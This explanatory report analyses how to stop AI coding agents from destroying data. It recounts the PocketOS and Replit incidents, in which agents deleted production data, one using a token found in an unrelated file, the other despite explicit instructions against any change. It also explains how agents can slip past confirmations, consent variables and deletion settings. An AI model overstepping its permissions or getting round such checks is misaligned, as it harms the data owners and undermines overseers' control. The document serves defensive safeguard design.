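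The agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. In nine seconds, it found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request that deleted the production volume and the backups PocketOS could see.

The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's machine-generated identifier, but did not state an environment. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat such details with caution because they come partly from the chatbot. The guess is consistent with the request, though, because a random identifier would not have shown which environment the volume belonged to.

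Crane says Cursor's built-in instructions and his project's rules both prohibited what the agent did. The rule the agent quoted back to him forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a storage volume. A sensible reader would have applied it anyway, but a safeguard that relies on that kind of judgment is weak.

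Railway had a better safeguard, but only for people using its website. A volume deleted from the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect immediately, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also confirms the request, the token's wide powers and the recovery. Crane is the only source for the agent's task, the mismatched credential and the token's original purpose.

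Crane alerted Railway's executives within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later they still could not tell him whether they could recover the data, so he restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The restoration took about an hour and used disaster backups on separate storage, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). The deletion was still irreversible for the purposes of this report, because customers reached the counter before anyone could undo it. When nobody knows whether a backup exists or how to find it, recovery takes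 days longer.

### Neither agent's hand slipped

Both deletions were unauthorised acts. Nobody had asked for either, and Lemkin had expressly forbidden any change. An unauthorised act is deliberate, but for an agent this need only mean that it chose the command as a step towards some goal. The agent need not have acted with malice, or even have considered its instructions when it chose.

The PocketOS deletion was also a mistake, if the agent's explanation is right. The agent sent the intended command to the intended volume but was wrong about where that volume belonged. The Replit deletion may have followed a mistake about the empty queries. Neither case looks like a slip, and accidental activation hardly applies to a program, which can't physically bump a control.

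Red switch covers in the cockpit are best at stopping accidental knocks. They stop some slips, but they don't prevent mistakes or unauthorised acts. These limits are discouraging for anyone who hopes to put a software version of the cover in front of an AI agent.

### A second step costs a program almost nothing

The usual software cover is a question such as "Are you sure?" or a flag that the user must add to a command. Like a switch cover, it protects people only until they answer the question or add the flag out of habit.

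A program that can supply the second step itself may do so almost every time from the start. The step takes only a few more words of output and perhaps a second of computing time. It requires no effort that would discourage its use, and it interrupts no routine movement.

Many tools even show an agent how to get past the cover. When a program tries to run a dangerous command with nobody at the keyboard, the tool may stop and print an error such as one Madden quotes, "Use --force to run this command without user interaction". An agent trying to finish a task reads this as the next instruction. Madden blames this pattern for a case in which a request involving one database field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed to production and the tool never checked. Madden is promoting a rival design, but readers can check the error messages for themselves.

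Unlike a simple script, a language model may stop or ask when it receives a warning, because the warning becomes part of the text it uses to work out its next step. This probably happens quite often, but published incidents cannot show how often, because people rarely report cases where an agent left a database alone. The prohibitions at Replit and PocketOS were also text given to a model, and both failed. Designers should treat a warning as a possible reduction in risk of unknown size, and add another safeguard in case it fails.

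### When typing the name helps

After the deletion, Crane called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggested, for example, typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. But an agent can type the volume's name itself. A text message would reach a person, provided the agent cannot read the messages on that person's phone.

Typing the name can still expose a wrong target. An agent that has to write down which volume it is deleting, and in which environment, may have to look this up, and may then find that it had the wrong one. A pilot should say "engine one" instead of "the engine" for the same reason.

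Suppose Railway had required the agent to enter the volume's name and environment in April. The agent could have looked up the name, but a name like "database-volume" doesn't identify the environment. It believed that the volume belonged to staging, so it would have entered "staging" as the environment. Railway would have refused the deletion if it had checked that entry against its own record of where the volume was in use, but not if it had only required the field to be filled in.

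The comparison turns the confirmation from a guard into an interlock. The command takes effect only if

$$\text{command} \land (\text{stated target} = \text{target in the live record}).$$

Something other than the agent has to check the agent's statement. An agent that checks the statement against its own notes will find that they agree, much as the crews at Minot found that the missiles matched the mission they had in mind. The provider should also avoid showing the right answer beforehand. If the request form already says "production", the agent can copy the word without relating it to the task, and the provider can't tell from the statement what the agent assumed.

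After a mismatch, an error reading "this volume is in production, not staging" will lead an honest human to stop. An agent might stop too, or it might correct the field and resend the request. The second request would not rest on the same false belief, but it could still be unauthorised. If the command is destructive, it seems better for a mismatch to lock the request until a person has looked at it.

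Even a careful check of an agent's statement only tests whether the agent has the right target. The Replit incident involved a single database, so an agent that named it correctly would have passed. If the agent had a false belief, it was about what the database needed, which can't be checked against a record of names and environments.

### Interlocks on data

Interlocks lose much less of their effectiveness than covers do when moved from cockpits to computing, because they never depended on the operator's effort or habits. A server rejects a request that fails the interlock's condition, no matter how quickly, confidently or often the agent sends it. The hard part is choosing a condition that the agent cannot meet by itself.

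Deletion protection is the simplest example. The owner switches on a setting for a database or volume, and the provider rejects every request to delete it until somebody switches the setting off. If the agent's credentials allow it to change the setting, it can switch the protection off and then delete the database or volume, so the setting is only a guard that adds a step. The setting works as an interlock only if switching it off requires a credential that the agent does not hold.

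With limited credentials, a command runs only if the agent's token permits it. A token that works only in staging cannot delete anything in production, whatever the agent believes about the volume. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane says that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment, but that the creation process did not make the choice obvious and made the broadest token the easiest to create.

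Both may have missed the more useful restriction, which was to limit the token to operations on domains. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, so this limit would have saved the volume without preventing the token's intended use. If those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production, and limiting it to that environment would not have saved the volume. Railway's list of token types distinguishes them by where they apply rather than by which operations they allow, except for a method for outside applications.

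Nor is it enough to limit the token that somebody hands to the agent. As Prisma's *How to Use AI Safely and Responsibly* warns, a coding agent on a developer's computer runs with the developer's permissions and can read the developer's files. If $K$ is the set of credentials within the agent's reach and $A_k$ is what credential $k$ allows, the agent can do everything in

$$A = \bigcup_{k \in K} A_k.$$

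One forgotten token with full powers makes the limits on all the others irrelevant. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service that signs in through the browser, issues short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. This reduces $K$, which is what PocketOS needed, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target inside a permitted project. Abdelwahab's claim that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

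A third condition is that nothing is using the resource. Crane complains that Railway did not check whether a running service depended on the volume. Such a check would very likely have stopped the deletion. It also reflects the potential harm better than a label does, because a volume marked "staging" by mistake would still show live connections. But an agent that can stop the service can satisfy the condition, just as a pilot can pull a thrust lever to idle before shutting the engine down. Stopping the service would at least cause a visible outage while the data still existed.

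| Condition for deletion | PocketOS | Replit | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has switched deletion protection off | Stops it, unless the found token could change the setting | Probably no help, since the agent could empty the database without removing it | Switch it off first |
| The credential allows this operation here | Stops it, if no broader token is within reach | Stops it once test and live data are separate | Find another credential |
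| Nothing is using the resource | Very likely stops it | Little help, since ordinary changes also happen while a database is in use | Stop or disconnect whatever is using it |

The Replit column shows that protecting a database from deletion does not protect the data in it. An agent can empty the database without deleting it, and this may look like normal activity to the provider.

Replit responded within days by introducing separate development and production databases, initially in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it only through a copy. This separation serves the same purpose as a second missile store. With these limits in place, Lemkin's agent could have destroyed only test data, even if it ignored his instructions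 in capital letters.

Structural changes that the agent makes to the development database can still reach the live one, because Replit applies them when the owner publishes the application. A column the agent removed in development can therefore disappear from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could lose data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval. One worrying default is that publishing drops a table's data if the owner renames the table and does not confirm the rename when asked. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. An application may use an outside database through a stored password, and an agent that can read the password may be able to write to that database.

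Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Deletions requested by programs now have the same 48-hour grace period as those made in the dashboard, and it covers backups too. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so even a tenth of that delay would have been enough. A grace period also works whatever caused the deletion, including causes that no interlock checks for. It would not help if a table were emptied but its volume were not deleted. Recovering that data requires a rollback like the one that restored Lemkin's.

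### Prisma's consent rule

Prisma's `prisma migrate reset` command wipes a database and rebuilds its structure. Developers use it to start over with test data. Older versions of Prisma suggested the command whenever a database got into a state they could not handle, so people and agents sometimes ran it on data they needed.

In August 2025 Prisma (2025) added a check that looks for signs in the tool's environment that a coding agent is running it. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* names six such agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Replit. If one of them tries to reset the database with the flag that skips the usual confirmation question, the tool refuses. The agent is then supposed to explain the command to the user, warn that it destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for explicit consent.

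A refusal that tells the agent to ask a person is clearly better than an error message that tells it to add `--force`. An agent that follows instructions will ask before running a reset that nobody requested, which adds a short delay.

Prisma's consent rule for its reset command is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because the agent itself records the user's consent. According to *reset*, the command's documentation page, the agent sets a variable once the user has consented, then runs the command again. The tool can check that the variable has a value but not that a person agreed, and an agent can set the variable without asking anybody. The rule therefore works as an interlock only if the agent is honest or obedient enough to follow it.

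The check also depends on Prisma recognising the agent. A new or modified agent may not leave the expected signs, in which case Prisma treats it as a person who has chosen to skip the question. Madden concedes that an agent with the database password can also bypass Prisma and send its own commands.

Other commands can destroy a database without looking destructive. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma use a scratch copy called a shadow database, which the tool wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. If someone enters the address of a real database in that setting, planning a change erases it. Madden links this danger to an incident in late July 2026, when a developer found every table in a production database empty ten minutes into a session with an agent. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news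 report, appears to describe the same incident. It says that Claude Opus 5 confused the production database with a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. The consent rule, nearly a year old by then, covers resets but not commands that plan a change.

Prisma 8, the version that Madden describes, removes both the reset command and the shadow database. It also stores a marker in each database that records the version of that database's structure. Every planned change specifies the structure version it starts from, and Prisma blocks the change if the database's marker doesn't match. This check is an interlock on the database's live state, and an agent has no reason to tamper with it during ordinary work.

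Madden says the marker check will stop a change sent to the wrong database, but this works only when the two databases differ in structure. Companies often keep staging and production at the same version so that tests are realistic, in which case the markers match and the change can run on either. The marker records a database's structure but doesn't identify it as staging or production, which is what an agent that has confused the two needs to know. For a change that would destroy data, the new tool's direct update command lists exactly what would be lost and won't continue without a flag accepting that list. The list is much more informative than a general warning, but an agent can still type the flag.

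Prisma next plans to run changes from its own servers after taking a backup, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs a password that can alter production. That would deal with most of these gaps.

### A wrong refusal is cheap

In an aircraft, a wrong refusal can contribute to deaths, as the spoiler interlock did at Warsaw. When a cloud provider wrongly refuses to delete a volume, the owner pays for another day's storage while an engineer finds out why the request failed and deletes the volume with the proper credential. Because a wrong deletion does great harm and a wrong refusal is usually an annoyance, a designer can accept an interlock that wrongly refuses commands far more often than an aircraft's could.

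Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 legitimate deletions a year and an interlock refuses 50 of them. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to sort out each refusal, that takes 12.5 hours a year. Lemkin lost about 100 hours even though he got his data back. At these rates, the interlock saves as much time as it takes up if it prevents one loss like his every eight years.

Refusing a deletion does more harm when the problem is urgent, as when a disk is exposing private data or has filled up overnight and stopped a service. In most such cases the agent can do something reversible first, such as disconnecting the exposed disk or adding space to the full one, and leave the deletion to a person. A pilot with a burning engine has no reversible step that works nearly as well.

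The more serious problem is that people get tired of refusals and give the agent a more powerful credential. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to get a Railway token produced one with more access than the work required, and that happened without any refusals. An interlock that blocks routine work every hour will push developers to create tokens with full access, and those tokens will still be in a file when an agent searches for one.

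## Human approval of an agent's destructive command

Developers get tired of approval prompts, as they do of refusals, because most of them interrupt work that was fine. A person who reads a prompt carefully can stop any kind of wrong command, including one that passes every interlock. But people accept nearly all prompts, and in one large experiment they accepted most of the dangerous ones too.

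### What the approver sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The approval prompt shows the command, usually with a short description by the agent. The user can allow the command once, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

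A reviewer often can't judge a command from its text alone. An attentive engineer might have refused the PocketOS deletion because nobody had asked for one, but could not have seen from the command that the volume was in production. If the agent had added a description, it would presumably have called the volume "staging".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples, adapted from an internal incident log, of destructive commands that would have looked reasonable to an approver. In the first, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. In the second, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only their local copies.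 An approver would have had to notice that each command went further than the request.

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send requests to a cloud provider. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

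### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at 93 per cent. The company says that such a high rate suggests many people are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the rate is poor evidence of it. If a share $d$ of the prompts is dangerous, and the approver refuses a share $c$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

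$$\text{refusal rate} = dc + (1-d)f.$$

If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who catches every dangerous command and one who catches none differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Both could approve about 97 per cent of prompts, and nearly all of their refusals would be of harmless commands they didn't want for some other reason.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely than at commands. Part of the gap in rejection rates must arise because people turn down plans that leave something out or that take an approach they don't want, and neither reason applies to a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, developers evidently do read plans, and "delete the staging copy of the orders" is probably easier to judge than a line of code containing a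 long identifier.

Experienced users more often let Claude Code run without any manual approval, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the share at about 20 per cent among new users and more than 40 per cent among those with 750 or more sessions. Anthropic cautions that manual approval is the default, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted the agent to be more independent and have now found the setting.

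The same users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise edits to a program, because anyone can reverse them. It would not have saved PocketOS's volume, because the agent deleted it with a single request, leaving no later step to interrupt.

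### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Planting a dangerous command in a permission prompt is a better way to find out whether people read the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

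Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow a command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer looking after her own customers' data would probably do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were obviously dangerous, unlike the PocketOS request. Anthropic also sells a product that is more useful when it runs for hours without interruption. The 13.6 per cent figure is better taken as a sign that careless approval is very common than as a constant for use in other calculations.

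Fatigue, the usual explanation for careless approval, seems to account for only part of it in the study. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, so they missed about 83 per cent even while they were fresh. A company that cuts the number of prompts without changing how people answer the rest should not expect much improvement.

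Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action the user had not explicitly asked for that was about as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, or worse. The share was 2.4 per cent among sessions that used the classifier. The comparison is weak because people may choose manual approval for different work, and flagged sessions aren't a fair sample of all sessions. The 6.3 per cent is still a good reason to doubt that an approval prompt reliably stops this kind of action.

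In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. As a result, many users now see few or no prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Given a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, that advice makes sense only if reviewing a change is a different activity from answering a prompt.

### Why people miss rare dangers

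Baggage screeners and radiologists have the same problem as the testers, because they search a long series of images for something that is rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that the rarity of a target leads to "disturbingly inaccurate performance". Untrained observers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when they appear in 10 per cent of images or fewer, according to a summary of this research in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

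Extensive practice doesn't remove the effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff thinks the players adjusted to how often each item came up and gave the rarest ones a low priority.

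This adjustment is reasonable for somebody who wants to be right as often as possible. If $p$ is the share of dangerous commands, an approver should refuse when

$$\frac{P(\text{what he sees} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{what he sees} \mid \text{safe})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a wrong refusal}}{\text{cost of a wrong approval}}.$$

If one command in a thousand is dangerous and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the right-hand side is 999. The approver should then refuse only when the evidence favours danger by more than 999 to one, and someone who approved everything would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But wrongly approving a deletion is far more harmful than wrongly refusing one. If it does 10,000 times as much harm, the right-hand side falls to about 0.1, and the approver should refuse unless the evidence favours safety by at least ten to one. People who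 have seen a thousand harmless prompts seem to drift towards the threshold of 999, which is much too high for destructive commands.

Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers mixed in bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people afterwards whether they had been right. A provider that greys out the "approve" button for 20 seconds is relying on a kind of delay that failed in these experiments.

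The bursts also produced more false alarms. This is a serious drawback in radiology, where a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. It matters much less here, because wrongly refusing a deletion wastes little more than an engineer's time. A company could occasionally send its approvers a false request, set up so that approving it deletes nothing, and tell them straight away how they did. The false requests should vary, because approvers might get better at catching only the kinds of error the company plants.

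The approver of a deletion may read every character of the command and still see nothing wrong, because the fact that makes it dangerous isn't in the text. A screener searching an image, by contrast, can see the knife once he looks at the right part of the picture.

### A recommendation that people follow

An approval prompt is also a recommendation, because the agent's earlier work led it to propose the command. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes what people do when a usually reliable machine recommends the wrong action.

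Students in Skitka's experiments flew a simplified simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map, while an automated aid announced events and indicated which button to press. She told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Six times in a session, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted these instruments. For example, it reported that a gauge had entered its red zone when it had not.

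In the experiment that compared crews, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. A second person made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students in advance that they must verify. Only explaining beforehand that people tend to trust such aids too much, and how this leads to errors, helped. Students who heard this explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training.

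Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude in their journal article on the experiment that teams and people working alone were equally likely to follow wrong instructions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a comparison of 48 crews with 48 individuals could miss a modest benefit from adding a second person. The second student was also busy with a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, much like an engineer who answers an agent's prompts while doing something else. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what an undistracted checker can do. Professional pilots in a parallel NASA study made the same kinds of error in two-person crews. That study had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

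An earlier experiment by Skitka shows why organisations keep such aids anyway. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, and those without it to about 84%. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. An aid can therefore improve overall accuracy while making its own errors harder to catch. A company that measures its agent by the number of tasks completed will notice the improvement long before it notices the uncaught errors.

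### The Hawaii missile alert

A rarer, more alarming prompt isn't enough either, because the person answering it may already be convinced that they should approve. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2018) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC regulates the US systems that carry such alerts to phones, televisions and radios. The message told people to seek shelter immediately and said it was not a drill.

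The agency had been running a drill, but according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the officer who sent the alert thought the attack was real. He reportedly answered yes to a software prompt to confirm that he wanted to send it. If he believed a missile was on its way, his answer was truthful, and he had good reason to give it quickly.

At first, in January, the FCC said it was unclear whether the officer had mistaken the drill for an attack or had sent the alert by accident while knowing it was a drill, according to Next TV's *FCC*. If the officer knew it was a drill, the error was a slip, and a more specific confirmation question could have caught it. "Send a live missile warning to every phone in Hawaii?" would identify the alert as live, which "Are you sure?" does not.

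No wording of the confirmation question would have caught a mistaken belief, because an officer who believes a missile is coming wants to send the alert. He would have had to check evidence that could contradict him, such as a warning feed that showed no launch. The same is true of an engineer who is convinced that a volume is unused when he is asked on screen whether he really wants to delete it.

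Hawaii was also slow to correct the alert. The agency realised its error quickly, but it took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It had no plan for retracting a false alarm. A technician could easily have prepared a retraction message in advance, which would have shortened the panic regardless of what the officer had believed.

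### Ten careful reviews instead of a thousand prompts

Suppose that a company's agents produce 1,000 prompts a week and that a person spends 20 seconds on each. This takes

$$1{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 20{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 5.6 \text{ hours}.$$

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 commands are irreversible. If the other 990 run without a prompt and someone spends ten minutes on each of the ten, the work takes

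$$10 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 100 \text{ minutes} \approx 1.7 \text{ hours}.$$

Each dangerous command gets 30 times as much attention, and the company saves almost four hours a week. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds for any agent that does mostly routine work.

All of this assumes that somebody can identify the ten irreversible commands. A rule that flags too many soon uses up the time saved, because at 34 flagged commands a week, the careful reviews take longer than the thousand quick ones did. Any irreversible commands the rule misses run without review. But an imperfect rule can still be an improvement. If it finds eight of the ten, and careful reviewers catch half of the wrong ones among those eight, the company stops 40 per cent of its wrong deletions, roughly three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

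That estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it treats the two commands the rule misses as no more likely to be wrong than the eight it finds. The missed commands may well be wrong more often, because a rule is most likely to find obvious deletions, which people were already wary of.

The cloud provider or the database is therefore a better place to sort commands than the agent's own window. A request that reaches the provider specifies the operation and the volume it affects, however the agent wrapped the command. A user's rule that lets all Python scripts run without approval has no effect there. For databases, the tool that applies a change can hold it if any data would be lost.

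Wrong deletions remain rare among the requests even when approvers review carefully. If one proposed deletion in a hundred is wrong, a company with ten proposals a week will see about five wrong ones a year, rare enough that people tend to miss them. Planting one wrong request each week would raise the share to about one in ten and give approvers some practice at refusing. How they use the ten minutes of review still matters a great deal.

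### A callout for one deletion

A good cockpit callout names a unique target, the evidence and the expected result, and requires the second pilot to check an instrument before answering. The same elements work for approving a deletion. For example, an online shop asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent selects volume `vol-81c4` for deletion, having classified it as an old test copy of the shop's orders.

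1. The agent sends the provider a request, and the provider holds it. The request reads: "Delete `vol-81c4`, named `orders-old`, in staging. The connection log shows no program using it since 2 September. This destroys 40 gigabytes of test orders, and there is no other copy. Staging storage should fall by 40 gigabytes, and the live shop should keep taking orders." It also lists anything that the agent has already done to the volume.
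2. The provider shows the approver only the identifier. He looks it up in the provider's dashboard with his own login, which the agent cannot use, and reads which environment the volume belongs to, what is connected to it, when a program last wrote to it and where its backups are.
3. He types the volume's name, its environment and the time of the last write into an empty form, which has no "yes" button.
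4. The provider compares his entry with the agent's request and with its own live record. If the three agree, it shows him the agent's evidence and expected loss, and he decides. If any of them differ, it locks the request until someone has found out why.

The confirmation includes the time of the last write because the approver can't guess it. Names and environments repeat from week to week, so an approver could soon type "staging" as automatically as Delta's crew answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light".

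The agent's reasons are best held back until the approver has looked for himself, because he can be swayed by them, like a nurse who hears the dose before checking it. Anthropic made a similar choice for its classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose. An agent could otherwise argue, in Anthropic's example, that a target is "definitely agent-owned". When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and people are hardly less open to persuasion than a classifier.

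The approval should cover one command on one volume and expire after a few minutes, because an idle volume may soon be in use. It should never become a standing rule. Anthropic studied the dangerous commands its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as consent. For example, it mistook a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) for permission to overwrite the shared history, as a tired colleague could easily do.

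### When the diagnosis is wrong

Having an agent name the volume it is about to delete can help the human approver catch a command aimed at the wrong volume. This check is less useful when the agent has the right volume but is mistaken about it, for example in believing that its data is no longer needed, because the name alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

| What is wrong | Does the comparison stop it? | What the approver could notice |
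|---|---|---|
| The agent says "staging", but the volume is in production | Yes | Live connections and recent orders |
| The agent wrongly believes that nobody uses the volume | No | Activity after the date the agent gave |
| The same, but the agent disconnected the volume yesterday | No | Activity in the log from before the disconnection |
| The accounts department uses the volume once a quarter | No | Perhaps nothing, unless he asks the owner |

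The first row describes the PocketOS case, if the agent's account of its guess is accurate. The provider's record contradicts the request, so the deletion stops even if the approver is not paying close attention.

In the second row all the names match, so the approver can catch the error only by comparing the log with the agent's claim. He has a fair chance of catching it because the request gives a date he can check, whereas a vague claim such as "this volume appears to be unused" would leave him nothing specific to dispute. Approvers will probably still miss some of these errors, as most pairs of nurses missed the wrong dose in the simulated trial.

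The third row describes the same trap as the closed throttle at Kegworth, which is why the request lists the agent's earlier actions. The provider should take this list from its own log, because the agent may leave something out.

The callout does not reliably catch the last case, because the agent and the approver read the same accurate log, which shows no activity for two months, and draw the same wrong conclusion. A backup or a grace period longer than a quarter would protect the data. Asking the accounts department would too, but the approver would have to know that the department exists and might care about the data.

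No participant in these experiments did exactly what the callout requires, so its benefits are predicted from related findings. It would be easy to test the callout with Anthropic's method, by planting wrong deletions of each kind and counting how many are approved.

### Ten minutes during an outage

The natural objection is that ten minutes is far too long when a service is down. For example, an agent may find at 3 a.m. that a full disk has stopped an online shop, and propose deleting an old volume to make room. The approver is asleep, and the shop loses money every minute it is down.

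When adding space or some other reversible step won't do, the review is worth its delay if

$$q \times c \times L > D \times t,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the proposed deletion is wrong, $c$ the chance that the review catches it, $L$ the loss from a wrong deletion, $D$ the cost of the outage per minute and $t$ the length of the delay in minutes. Suppose the outage costs \$500 a minute, losing the database would cost \$1 million, and the review catches half of the errors. A ten-minute review then pays for itself if more than one proposed deletion in a hundred is wrong.

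A proposed deletion is also most likely to be wrong during an outage, when the agent and the engineers are working from an incomplete diagnosis, the readings are abnormal, and everyone wants to act decisively.

The company can shorten the review and keep its most valuable part, the comparison that stops a wrong target. An engineer already working on the outage needs perhaps two minutes to look up the identifier and type what the dashboard shows. On the same figures, a two-minute review is worthwhile if more than one deletion in 500 is wrong and the review catches half of the wrong ones. It will catch fewer wrong diagnoses than a longer review.

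The company can also decide some cases in advance, as nuclear plants should do with drastic steps. It might permit an agent to delete temporary files from a named disk once the disk is 95 per cent full, having checked beforehand that none are worth keeping. The condition should name the disk and the measurement, because a provider cannot test a condition such as "in an emergency". An agent whose task is failing may well judge that this is an emergency.

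If nobody answers the request, the provider should keep it on hold. This will sometimes prolong an outage, and a company that can't accept that should pay a second engineer to be on call rather than treat a lack of response as approval. Restoring a deleted volume shouldn't require calling an engineer, provided that the restored copy is placed beside the live data and doesn't overwrite it.

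## Second approvers, human and machine

If one engineer often misses a wrong deletion, a company can require a second approval from a colleague or another AI model. A model doesn't get bored and may cost only a few cents per review. But two approvals on a form can be falsely reassuring, as the nurses' signatures in the children's hospital were.

### Five conditions

The nuclear two-person rule and its failure at Minot suggest five conditions for a pair of approvers. Both must know the task. Each must be able to detect a wrong act by the other and to stop it, and neither may be able to act alone. They must also not fail together, as they would if the same thing misled both. The official rule omits this last condition, which the crews at Minot did not meet.

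| | Agent and one human | Agent and two humans | Agent and a copy of the same model | Agent and a different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the task | If the human knows the system | If both humans know the system | Yes, given the same instructions | Usually, given the same instructions |
| Each can detect a wrong act | If the human looks up the target | If both humans look it up | If the copy can look up the target | If the other model can look up the target |
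| Each can stop it | The human can, if the provider holds the command | Each human can, if one refusal is enough | The copy can, if the provider holds the command | The other model can, if the provider holds the command |
| Neither can act alone | Often unmet, because the human has an administrator's login | Met if no single login can delete the data | Met if each has its own credential and neither is enough | Met if each has its own credential and neither is enough |
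| They do not fail together | Doubtful if the human reads the agent's reasons first | Doubtful if both humans read the same summary | Least likely | Somewhat more likely than with a copy |

Software can meet some of these conditions better than people can. A server can block every deletion until it receives approvals from two separate credentials, and it can do this equally reliably at any hour. But two programs that use the same token count as one party, even if they exchange messages before approving.

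Each officer in a missile launch centre can stop the other from launching alone, but an approval prompt restrains only the AI agent, because the engineer who answers it can usually delete the storage volume without anyone else's approval. A company worried only about its agent may accept this, but engineers also delete things by mistake, and the prompt does not prevent that.

### Counting votes at AWS

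Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a close commercial equivalent of the two-person rule. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a person or program that attempts a protected operation only opens a request. AWS emails a team of approvers, who accept or refuse the request in a separate portal, and runs the operation automatically once enough of them accept. The request expires after 24 hours, and not responding counts as a refusal.

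This procedure largely prevents anyone from acting alone. AWS checks that the requester has permission for the operation before it asks the team, and checks again once the team has approved. An agent with full permissions therefore still needs the team's approval, and the team cannot give an agent permissions it lacks. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, even the administrator who manages the team needs its approval to change its members or the number of votes required.

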